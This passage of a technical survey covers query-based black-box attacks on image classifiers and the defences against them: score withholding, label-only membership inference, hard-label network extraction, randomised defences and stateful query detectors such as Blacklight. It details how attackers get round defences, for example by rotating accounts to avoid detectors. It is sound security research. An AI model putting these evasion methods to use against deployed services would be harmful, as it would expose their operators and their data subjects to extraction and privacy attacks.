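The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, meant to give researchers and standards bodies a common vocabulary. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues list query access as one of six capabilities an attacker of a predictive model may have. Such an attacker can submit queries to the model and receive predictions as labels or confidences. For generative models, they add that query access varies with how much the attacker can control the generation, for instance through settings that adjust the output's randomness, and with how much the service returns, such as log-probabilities or several alternative answers.

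NIST's glossary entry for *query access*, which is based on the taxonomy, reduces this to the ability to send queries to a trained model "and obtain predictions or generations". These definitions describe the kind of access an attacker has but don't set a number of queries. An attacker who can send ten queries and one who can send ten million both have query access, so a threat model that uses the term still needs to state a query budget.

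Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks that cause misclassification into two main classes, score-based and decision-based. They call reducing the number of queries the primary challenge, and write that recent techniques succeed with relatively few, "typically less than 1000". The only reference they give for this figure is the one they also cite for Bayesian optimisation.

As a general estimate, the figure understates how many queries an attacker needs. It fits untargeted attacks on undefended image classifiers, such as Square Attack and RayS. But the targeted version of Square Attack needed several thousand queries on average, even with access to full scores, and the best targeted label-only attack in the survey by Suya and colleagues usually failed with 10,000 queries.

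The taxonomy also describes a real case that supports measuring total effort. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing webpage detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them without optimisation, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

### What a common benchmark has mended

Zheng and colleagues created *BlackboxBench* because researchers had tested their attacks on different models and data, which made progress hard to judge. They ran 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks in 14,950 evaluations. They tested each query-based attack on the same CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each of these attacks, they reported the success rate and the mean and median number of queries.

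This benchmark fixes several of the faults. It includes targeted attacks and models trained to resist adversarial examples, as Suya and colleagues recommend. Hard tests matter because easy ones do not show which attacks are more effective. When Zheng and colleagues allowed score-based attacks to change each pixel value by up to 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack succeeded on all of them. At 1/255, none succeeded on more than 31%. They also plot the success rates of score-based attacks against the number of queries, so readers do not have to rely on averages alone.

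The benchmark also lacks a category for top-k access, since it sorts query-based attacks only into score-based and decision-based, and it does not rank them by running time. Its overall winners, MCG among score-based attacks and CISA among label-only attacks, both use surrogate models, a resource that some competing attacks do not have. Zheng and colleagues list surrogate-assisted score-based attacks separately, and among the other score-based attacks they rank Square Attack first for random search and SignHunter first for gradient estimation. But they group CISA with label-only methods that use no surrogate, such as HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT.

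The benchmark's graphs are also of limited help in estimating how many extra queries an attacker needs when a service hides its scores. For score-based attacks, they show how many images fool the model within a fixed perturbation bound, but for label-only attacks they show how large the perturbation still is. To compare the two, a reader would need to know how many label-only attacks had come within the same bound after each number of queries.

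## Withholding scores as a defence

A service can withhold information from attackers without changing its model. It can round or distort the confidence scores, return only the highest few, or return just the label. How much this protects the model depends on what attackers can still learn from labels, since a useful classifier has to return at least those.

### Early proposals

The early proposals came from privacy research. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) showed that an attacker who knew only a person's name could use a face-recognition model's confidence scores to reconstruct a recognisable picture of that person. The attacker repeatedly changes an image to raise the score for that name. The attack took about 20,600 queries per face. They suggested rounding the scores as one countermeasure.

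Shokri and colleagues (2017) introduced membership inference against machine-learning models, an attack that infers whether a record was in a model's training data. That fact alone can be harmful. If a hospital trains a model on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer. The attack works because models tend to give more confident predictions on records they were trained on. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on similar data, knowing which records each one used, and uses their scores to train a classifier that tells members from non-members. Shokri and colleagues considered two defences, rounding the scores and returning fewer of them.

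MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues (2019), adds carefully chosen noise to the scores to mislead the attacker's classifier. It never changes the predicted label, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

The effect of rounding depends on the attack. In the earlier logistic regression example, the attacker set all features to zero, saw a score of 0.269 and calculated that the model's constant was −1. If the service had rounded the score to 0.27, the attacker would have calculated −0.995, and if it had rounded to 0.3, −0.85. More queries with other inputs would reduce the error. Rounding is a better defence against membership inference. If a model gives a training record a score of 0.9999 and a similar new record 0.98, both round to 1.0 at one decimal place, so the attacker can't use the scores to tell them apart.

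Returning only the highest score does not hide this difference. Salem and colleagues found that an attacker without shadow models can call a record a member if its highest score is above a threshold.

### Membership inference from labels alone

Two teams tested in 2020 whether membership inference still works when the service returns no scores at all. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, started from a very simple attack that takes one query. The attacker calls a record a member if the model labels it correctly and a non-member if not. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of this "gap attack" is:

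1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

Suppose an attacker who sees only labels guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly. If the model labels all its training records correctly but only 60% of new ones, the attacker is right about every member and 40% of the non-members. With equal numbers of each, that is 70% overall, compared with 50% for random guessing.

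To do better, the attacker has to tell apart records that the model labels correctly. A confidence score would help, but when it is withheld, the attacker can use the distance to the decision boundary instead. The earlier logistic model, with a single feature, a weight of 2 and a constant of −1, changes its label at x = 0.5. An input at x = 1 is 0.5 from the boundary and has a score of 0.73, while an input at x = 1.5 is 1 from the boundary and has a score of 0.88. In a linear model, ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. This is only roughly true in a deep network, but it is close enough for the attack to work.

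The attacker uses a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump to measure the distance from a record to the model's decision boundary. If the distance is above a threshold, the attacker classifies the record as a member of the training set. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used a shadow model to choose the threshold. As a simpler measure, they also added random noise to the record many times and counted how often the label stayed correct.

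On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time and the score-based attack 88.1%. The table shows the accuracy on other data, where the label-only attack measured distance for the digits and used up to 10,000 noisy copies per record for the rest.

| Training data | Gap attack | Score-based attack | Label-only attack | Score-based attack against MemGuard |
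|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% | 50.0% |
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 50.0% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% | 50.0% |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, but left the label-only results unchanged. The gap attack still judged membership correctly for 73.9% of the hospital records. An attacker who can see scores can also see labels, so the 50% result shows only that the score-based attack was a poor test of the defence. That attack had learned to recognise members from the scores of undefended models, and nobody had adapted it to MemGuard. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend running the gap attack as a check. If a score-based attack does much worse than the gap attack, the defence has probably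 hidden the scores without protecting the data.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, reached the same result independently. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 model, MemGuard cut the AUC of a score-based attack from 0.87 to 0.52, while their distance attack stayed at 0.87. On a face-recognition model, the score-based attack fell from 0.76 to 0.51 and the distance attack stayed at 0.86.

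Their attacker also needs less preparation, because it doesn't need a shadow model. To choose a threshold, the attacker sends images of random noise, which cannot have been in the training data, and measures how far they are from the boundary.

Li and Zhang tested a second attack for an attacker who does have similar data. The attacker has the target label this data, trains a shadow model on the labels, and looks at the shadow model's scores for the record being tested. This takes one query for each record in the attacker's data set and none for the record being tested. The attack was less effective, with an AUC of 0.75 on the CIFAR-10 model, and on faces it did no better than the gap attack.

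### What the missing scores cost the attacker

A score-based attack needs one query per record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per record to match it by measuring distances, and Li and Zhang's results levelled off at about the same number. At the $0.10 per 1,000 queries that Choquette-Choo and colleagues assumed, 2,500 queries cost 25 cents. Testing 1,000 people would take 2.5 million queries and cost $250.

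Attacks can still work with fewer queries. Li and Zhang's attack already had an AUC of 0.82 on one CIFAR-10 model and 0.93 on a CIFAR-100 model with 131 queries per record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues beat the gap attack by four percentage points with fewer than 100 queries. Both teams doubted that a query limit would be a good defence, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues noted that an attacker could get around one by opening several accounts.

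These attacks are less of a concern for models that generalise well. The tests used small training sets, on which models memorise a great deal. The gap attack's 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 means the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. All the attacks weakened as the training set grew.

Accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members can also make an attack look more useful than it is. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attacks found nearly all the members, so most of their errors were false positives. At 88% accuracy, they would wrongly identify about 24% of non-members as members. If 100 of 10,000 people tested were in the training data, the attack would flag all 100, along with nearly 2,400 others. *OSLO* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of earlier label-only attacks, which find few members if the attacker can accept only a few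 false positives.

### Defences that work on the model

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found only two defences that consistently reduced membership inference, and both change how the model learns. One is strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The other is differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can influence the model, partly by adding noise during training. Both also protected unusual records, which are the easiest to identify.

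Differentially private training lowered the model's accuracy. When the researchers weakened the privacy settings until the model was about as accurate as an undefended one, the formal guarantee no longer meant much. They got the best compromise by training a model first on non-private data and then, with differential privacy, on the sensitive records. Li and Zhang also found that only strong regularisation or strong privacy noise helped, and that both reduced accuracy considerably.

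Some methods that make models more accurate on new data did not help as defences. In one experiment, training on shifted copies of each picture raised accuracy on new pictures from 49.7% to 58.7%. This weakened attacks based on confidence and distance, but an attacker who queried shifted copies of a picture did better than before, because the model had learned to recognise those copies too.

### Extracting a neural network from its labels

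Copying a logistic regression model from labels takes about 50 times as many queries as copying it from scores. Neural networks are much harder to copy because the attacker has to recover many layers of weights. Most work on exact extraction concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which output the sum of their weighted inputs and a constant if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model. An attacker who sees precise scores can move an input along a straight line and look for sudden changes in the scores' slope, which show where a neuron switches. Labels reveal these switches only on the decision boundary, which is flat until a neuron switches and then bends.

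*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack based on these bends. The attacker uses labels to find a point on the decision boundary, then follows the boundary until it changes direction. Suppose the attacker finds bends at (1, 0) and (0, 2), both caused by the same first-layer neuron, which has two inputs. The neuron switches along the line through these points, 2x₁ + x₂ = 2, so its weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, with a constant of −2 on the same scale.

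The two bends do not show on which side of the line the neuron is active. To find out, the attacker follows the decision boundary away from the bend in both directions. On the active side, the neuron's output changes and affects later layers, so another bend caused by a later layer usually comes sooner. A single comparison may be wrong, so the attacker repeats it at other bends and goes with the majority. For 99% confidence, the attacker needs about 100 comparisons if each is right 65% of the time, and about 1,000 if each is right only 55% of the time.

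After recovering one layer, the attacker moves on to the next. The best previous label-only attack had to try every combination of signs, which limited it to networks with at most four neurons in two hidden layers. Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered most weights to 18 or more bits of precision and all the signs correctly.

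But they did not extract this network from start to finish using labels alone. For each layer, they assumed that the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They calculated some directions from the network's known weights instead of measuring them with queries. They also left out the time for sorting the bends by neuron, a step that would have taken weeks with a simple method. Even without this step, recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a machine with 256 processor cores, and finding the signs took another 8.5 hours. The results show that the main steps work on a network of this size, but they don't show that a customer of a service could have carried out the whole attack.

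Later papers have dealt with some of these problems and found others. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that a neuron that is almost always on rarely causes a bend, so a single one can block the attack. Finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sorts the bends by neuron much faster and reports that this speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude. It also extends the method to LeNet-5, a small image network of a different type.

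*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete label-only extraction of deep networks trained on real data. The attack calculates the signs from bends it has already found, so this step usually takes no extra queries. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but agreement on ordinary images may be different.

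The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's design and can send any numbers as inputs, with very high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would probably not allow such inputs. As far as published results show, returning only labels therefore still makes exact extraction of a large commercial network impractical. It protects much less against an attacker who would accept an approximate copy, like the surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on 800 labels.

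### Scores that mislead the attacker

Some defences still return scores but change them to send an attacker in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA), by Sizhe Chen and colleagues (2022), leaves the label alone and changes the margin between the top two scores. AAA calculates this margin from the network's raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities, so it can be larger than 1.

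In the simplest version, the service divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the order within each one. With intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who has reduced the margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2 and discards a useful change. But an attacker who suspects this can keep the changes that make the margin look larger. A later version mixes rising and falling sections, so neither keeping apparent decreases nor keeping apparent increases works throughout. *Dashed Line Defense* shows that the attacker can still switch from one rule to the other after making no progress for a while.

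The Dashed Line Defense splits each interval into many narrow strips and uses two different formulas in alternate strips. With the settings from the experiments, true margins of 4.9, 4, 3.5 and 3 appear as 5.23, 0.6, 0.75 and 3.9. An attacker who goes from 4.9 to 4 sees a large improvement and accepts it. After that, every picture with a smaller true margin looks worse, until the label flips. An attacker who prefers larger margins has a similar problem.

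The researchers tested these defences with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing 2,500 queries per photograph and setting ε to 0.05. Besides the standard attack, they tried one version that switches direction when it gets stuck and two that sometimes accept a change that seems to hurt the attack. The table shows how many photographs WideResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, still labelled correctly.

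| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most effective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise added to each input, lower setting | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Random noise added to each input, higher setting | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, simplest version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, later version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

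The simplest version of AAA performed best against the standard attack but worst once the attacker adapted. The Dashed Line Defense performed best against the adapted attacker, and it also ranked first on the two other classifiers in the study.

An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place has a harder task than the last column suggests. The version of the attack that worked best against the Dashed Line Defense left 58.1% of photographs correctly labelled when there was no defence, compared with 1.6% for the standard attack. The attacker can try several versions, but this takes extra queries.

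The researchers also proved that the standard attack has very little chance of success, even with unlimited queries, if each step changes the margin only slightly. The proof applies to a variant of the defence that chooses between the two formulas at random, when the true margin starts at 6 or more. If no step changes the margin by more than 0.5, for example, the chance is at most 1 in 2,048. In the experiments, the standard attack succeeded against this variant on nearly 30% of photographs, so its steps must often have been larger, or its starting margins smaller, than in this example.

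None of these results covers an attacker who ignores the scores. The Dashed Line Defense never changes a label, so it has no effect on label-only attacks, a limitation stated in the paper. RayS, a label-only attack, would probably leave far fewer than 60.9% of the labels correct on WideResNet-50. With the same ε, it fooled the related ResNet-50 on nearly every photograph, usually within a few hundred queries. Against untargeted attacks, even a perfect method of distorting scores can only force the attacker to use a label-only method such as RayS. It may protect more against targeted attacks, for which the known label-only methods are much less efficient.

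### Random answers

A service can also try to make the labels unreliable by adding randomness. It might randomly crop each picture or add noise to it before classifying it, or randomly switch off some of the network's neurons. An attacker who sends the same picture twice can then get different labels.

Wrong answers are a serious problem for HopSkipJump, which finds the decision boundary by binary search. A single one sends the search into the wrong half, and it stays there. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured the effect by replacing some of a handwritten-digit classifier's answers with random wrong labels. The figures are the median size of the change the attack makes to an image, so smaller is better for the attacker.

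| Answers replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Sending every query three times and taking the majority answer helped, but it took more than twice as many queries as the adapted attack, PopSkipJump, and gave worse results.

PopSkipJump assumes that the chance of getting the original label changes smoothly from low to high along the line from the adversarial image to the original. The attacker starts with a rough estimate of the midpoint of this change, how steep it is and how often the answers are wrong. After each answer, the attacker updates the estimate and queries the point that should reveal the most. The search stops when further queries would reduce the number needed in the next step by less than the number added.

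The attacker then sends random probes around the boundary point, as in HopSkipJump, but uses the estimated noise to decide how many are necessary. If the boundary is sharp and a share q of the answers is wrong, the formula in the paper implies that the number of probes needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2q)². Compared with an attack without noise, the attacker needs about 1.2 times as many probes when 5% of the answers are wrong, about 1.6 times as many at 10%, 4 times as many at 25%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

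A little noise therefore barely hinders the attacker, and a lot ruins the service for everyone else. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, a customer will probably look for another provider, while the attacker only needs four times as many probes.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump against other researchers' randomised defences, using 500 pictures each of digits and CIFAR-10 objects. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump found changes about as small as HopSkipJump did on the same classifiers without randomness. They concluded that these defences offer almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks. This is true of the size of the changes, but the defences did increase the number of queries needed, which could reach a million at high noise levels. An adversarial image also may not fool a randomised classifier every time. The researchers measured the distance to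 the point where the original and the wrong label are equally likely, so an image at that point would fail about half the time.

### The email filter that showed its scores

An operator may reveal scores without meaning to. In 2019, researchers copied an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, where recipients could read them. The researchers collected the scores, trained their own model on them, and used this copy to learn what made a message more likely to pass.

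The headers gave outsiders score-based access to the filter. Removing the scores would have made the filter harder to copy without improving its decisions, and a spammer could still have used a test account, as in Lowd and Meek's study.

### Higher costs for attackers and customers

Withholding scores forces attackers to make more queries, but how many more depends on the attack. A membership test needs about 2,500 queries instead of one, while an untargeted attack on an image classifier needs only about four times as many on average. The increase is much larger for targeted attacks, as tests by Suya and colleagues showed.

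Withholding scores does not fix the model's underlying weakness. The decision boundary still runs close to ordinary images, and a model that has memorised its training data still responds differently to those records. A better label-only attack, as HopSkipJump and RayS were when they appeared, can also reduce the number of extra queries needed without scores, even if the service does not change. Addressing the cause requires changing the model, for example by using differentially private training against membership inference.

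Withholding scores also deprives honest customers of information. Suppose a clinic uses a model to check scans and sends every scan with a confidence below 90% to a doctor. If the service returns only "healthy" or "ill", the clinic can no longer tell which results are doubtful. It also cannot rank the scans by urgency or choose a lower threshold for a dangerous disease. The clinic could estimate the confidence by sending noisy copies of each scan, as an attacker does, but an attacker may be interested in only one scan, while the clinic would have to do this for all of them. With 100 copies each, 10,000 scans would take a million queries.

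Distorted scores can be worse than none if the customer trusts them. With two classes, a true margin of 4 gives 98% confidence, but the Dashed Line Defense would show a margin of 0.6, or 65%. A result with a true margin of 3, or 95%, would appear as 98%, so the clinic would send the wrong scan to the doctor. Rounding scores to two decimal places would hardly affect the clinic, but it changed the attacker's estimate by only half a per cent in the logistic regression example.

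## Services that watch the history of queries

Researchers usually count queries on the assumption that the model classifies each input separately and keeps no record of it, so the ten-thousandth near-copy of a photograph is treated the same as the first. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that a service can instead keep a record of past queries and look for an attack in progress, a defence called stateful detection. Earlier defences had tried to recognise adversarial examples one at a time, which had proved very difficult.

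### An alarm for queries that lie close together

Chen and colleagues assumed that customers need an account to query the model. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account and handles every new image in four steps:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector compares this list with those of the account's earlier queries and finds the 50 nearest.
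3. It calculates the average distance to these 50.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the service can close the account and clear its history. Otherwise the detector stores the new list and waits for the next query.

Comparing pixel values directly would be simpler, but turning a picture by a few degrees can change most of them. The encoder has to give similar pictures similar lists. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of images to make this sum small:

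‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the lists for an image and an altered copy, and e₃ and e₄ are the lists for two different images. The first term reduces the distance between e₁ and e₂, and the second increases the distance between e₃ and e₄ until it reaches √10, or about 3.2.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. Real traffic may be less varied. Even at 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 images a day would lose an account about once a day. They acknowledged that a service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

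The detector was tested against targeted label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with ε = 0.05. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Both attacks always succeeded, but the attacker would have needed a new account after each alarm.

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, used the same detector against attackers who make a model do a different task. They give a limit of Q / (k + 1) alarms for Q queries, because the detector needs k stored queries before it can check the next one and starts again after each alarm. With k = 50, the limit for the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries is 288 alarms, so the detector caught that attack as often as its design allows. An attack that takes 328 queries, as RayS did in one untargeted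 test on ImageNet, would cause at most six alarms, and one that takes 50 would cause none.

The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues devised against their own detector set off 97 alarms on average. They also estimated the time and money needed to avoid every alarm with a single account. If the service keeps each query for 100 hours, one adversarial example would take more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the example would cost about $1,500 at Google Cloud Vision's price at the time, compared with about $20 without the detector. A customer who sent Google's maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill only 5.5 GB, which would cost the service about 14 cents a month to store.

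The detector cannot catch transfer attacks, so Chen and colleagues combined it with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from other models. This cut the error rate under one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The detector also doesn't help if the attacker will accept any misclassified image. Their original classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker could expect to find an error after sending about 13 ordinary images.

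### Fingerprints in one shared store

*Blacklight*, which appeared in 2020 and in its published form in 2022, describes a detector that compares each query with the recent queries of all customers. Comparing whole pictures would be too slow. Its designers needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. It sorts the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide, so that most small changes disappear.
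2. It writes the binned values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet pictures).
3. It turns each run into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. A secret value goes into the calculation, so outsiders cannot predict the hashes.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50.

If more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any one stored picture, the service refuses the query. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs. Moving one value to another bin changes at most 20 of those runs, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same.

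Blacklight's designers tested it against five attacks on four image classifiers, with up to 100,000 queries per attack. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded. Detection took two to seven queries on average, except for the Boundary Attack, where it took 19 to 48. No attack succeeded when the service refused all flagged queries. Fewer than 0.1% of harmless test images caused a false alarm.

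On CIFAR-10, the designers compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector:

| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, 2019 detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, label-only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| Parsimonious | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
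| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

They blamed the earlier detector's low figures on its clearing its history after each alarm. They thought it had to do this because its search slows down as the history grows. Once the history is cleared, an attacker can open another account and carry on.

The success rates against the 2019 detector assume that this attacker never runs out of accounts. Chen and colleagues had assumed that an attacker needs something like a phone number or a credit card to open each account. Their detector's coverage is low because its design lets it flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. How much this low coverage matters depends on the price of an account.

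Future attacks may need far fewer queries, so Blacklight's designers also tested it on the recorded attacks with queries removed. With 50 queries left in each attack, it detected 89% of the Boundary Attacks and all of the others. With only ten left, the detection rate ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the type of attack.

### Two hundred accounts

If a service allows each account 50 similar queries and an attack takes 10,000, the attacker needs 10,000 / 50 = 200 accounts. Opening them may be easy if the service asks only for an email address. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume in *Query Provenance Analysis* that switching accounts costs an attacker almost nothing. If every account needs its own phone number and payment card, the accounts could cost more than the queries.

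Keeping one store for all accounts stops attackers from avoiding detection by spreading their queries across accounts, because the fifty-first similar query raises the alarm whichever account sent it. But the store has to be much larger. Blacklight needs about 2 GB per million queries, so a service with 100 million queries a day would add 200 GB a day. A large company could afford this, especially if it cleared the store every day or two, as the designers suggest. Searching took a few milliseconds with 100,000 stored fingerprints, and the time hardly grew with the size of the store.

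False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose the detector mistakes two unrelated pictures for similar ones once in a billion comparisons. The chance of a false alarm is one in a million if it compares a customer's next picture only with that customer's last 1,000, but nearly 10% if it compares the picture with 100 million from all customers. Blacklight's false-alarm tests used sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images, which are too small to show what would happen with 100 million.

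Different customers also send the same pictures, such as news photographs. The second upload has the same fingerprint as the first, so Blacklight would refuse it. The service could make an exception for exact duplicates, since an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image. The exception would not help an honest customer who uploads a lightly edited copy.

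### More detection, more false alarms

All these detectors need a threshold for how similar queries may be. A stricter one catches more attackers and more honest customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived an upper limit on the detection rate for any given false-alarm rate f. In their model, an attack query is an earlier picture plus random noise with standard deviation β in each pixel value. The detection rate cannot be higher than the probability that:

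length of the noise ≤ K × M / (1 − f)

M is the average distance between two honest pictures. K compares the most and the least that the detector's encoding can stretch a distance, and is never below 1. Reducing false alarms shrinks the right-hand side, which lowers the limit on detection. The limit also falls if honest pictures are more alike, or if the attacker spreads the queries more widely by using a larger β, which makes the noise longer.

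The formula gives the direction of the trade-off but little idea of its size. For a picture with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and β = 0.01, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.55. If honest pictures are on average 10 apart (an invented figure), the right-hand side is at least 10, and the formula allows a detection rate of practically 100% with no false alarms.

Hooda and colleagues also measured the trade-off between detection and false alarms by running Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on large samples of harmless images from two collections, up to a million from each, and on noisy copies of 100 images. Both detectors caught more of the noisy copies only by raising more false alarms, and wider noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both had trouble once β exceeded 0.01.

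Wider noise also gives the attacker a poorer estimate of the gradient, and Hooda and colleagues found that following such an estimate raised the model's error less.

### Frames from a fixed camera

Some honest customers send almost only near-identical images. A security camera that sends one frame a second of an empty car park produces 86,400 of them a day. The 2019 detector would probably close the customer's account within a minute, and Blacklight would reject most of the frames.

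In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tried to tell such customers from attackers by also tracking the model's scores. Their detector first looks for groups of similar queries. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector lists each query's score for the class that the model predicted for the first query.

In an attack on a cat picture, the scores might fall from 0.97 to 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, because the attacker builds each query on earlier answers. For a camera, they might be 0.95, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.96, with no trend. The operator can see these scores even if customers get only labels, so the method also works against label-only attacks.

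The detector then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a sequence depend on earlier ones. The test gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated scores would show at least as strong a pattern by chance. Lee and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.025 based on trials with Square Attack, where it caught all the attack sequences and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. A cut-off of 0.01 caught 52% of the attack sequences and flagged no harmless ones, while 0.05 raised the false alarms to 5%.

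They then compared their detector with Blacklight on four kinds of query sequence, using 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. They ran Blacklight with its standard settings and with settings tuned for the best overall accuracy. Each cell gives the number of sequences flagged, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, standard | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
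|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Random images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

After tuning, Blacklight raised no false alarms but missed about half of the attacks. The new detector made no mistakes, but each test had only 100 camera sequences, so a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could easily have gone unnoticed. The method also relies on benign sequences having no trend in their scores, but the scores for a camera's pictures might drift steadily as night falls or a car approaches.

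Li and colleagues examine the pattern of similarities instead of the scores. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attacker typically tries many variations of one picture, moves to a better one and starts again, so the links form a branching tree, while honest queries form scattered groups. Li and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. They also report that attackers who adapt to the defence have defeated several published detectors. Tests with standard attacks therefore probably overstate the protection.

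### What a budget means when the service remembers

The researchers tested these detectors on standard image collections and camera footage, not on commercial traffic. The tests don't establish whether commercial services run anything similar. An operator would have good reason not to publish the details, because the 2019 detector depends on a secret encoder and Blacklight depends on a secret value in its hashes.

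If a service keeps a history, the attacker's limit on near-copies depends on more than the total number of queries. Suppose the service allows s similar queries per account before an alarm and clears its history at regular intervals. An attacker with A accounts who waits T intervals can send at most s × A × T near-copies without an alarm. With 50 queries, 20 accounts and ten intervals, the limit is 10,000. If the service keeps one history for all accounts, the number of accounts no longer matters, and the same attacker can send only 500. Blacklight is much stricter than this example. Its designers calculated that an attacker who relied on daily resets would need 1,092 days to complete a HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10.

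Monitoring for similar queries affects some attacks much more than others. A detector should detect the many near-copies in a label-only membership test. It would probably miss a surrogate attack that uses unrelated photographs, or the few dissimilar queries that suffice to copy a logistic regression model from its scores. The surrogate attack by Papernot and colleagues would be easier to detect, because most of its queries are altered versions of earlier ones. Hooda and colleagues mention SEAT, a model extraction detector that can force an attacker to open up to 65 accounts to copy one model.

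A budget of 10,000 queries may therefore be realistic for an attacker who sends unrelated pictures, but not for one who must send near-copies from only a few accounts. A threat model for a monitored service should include how similar the queries are, how many accounts the attacker can use, and any penalties for flagged queries.

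## Assumed budgets against real prices, rate limits and penalties

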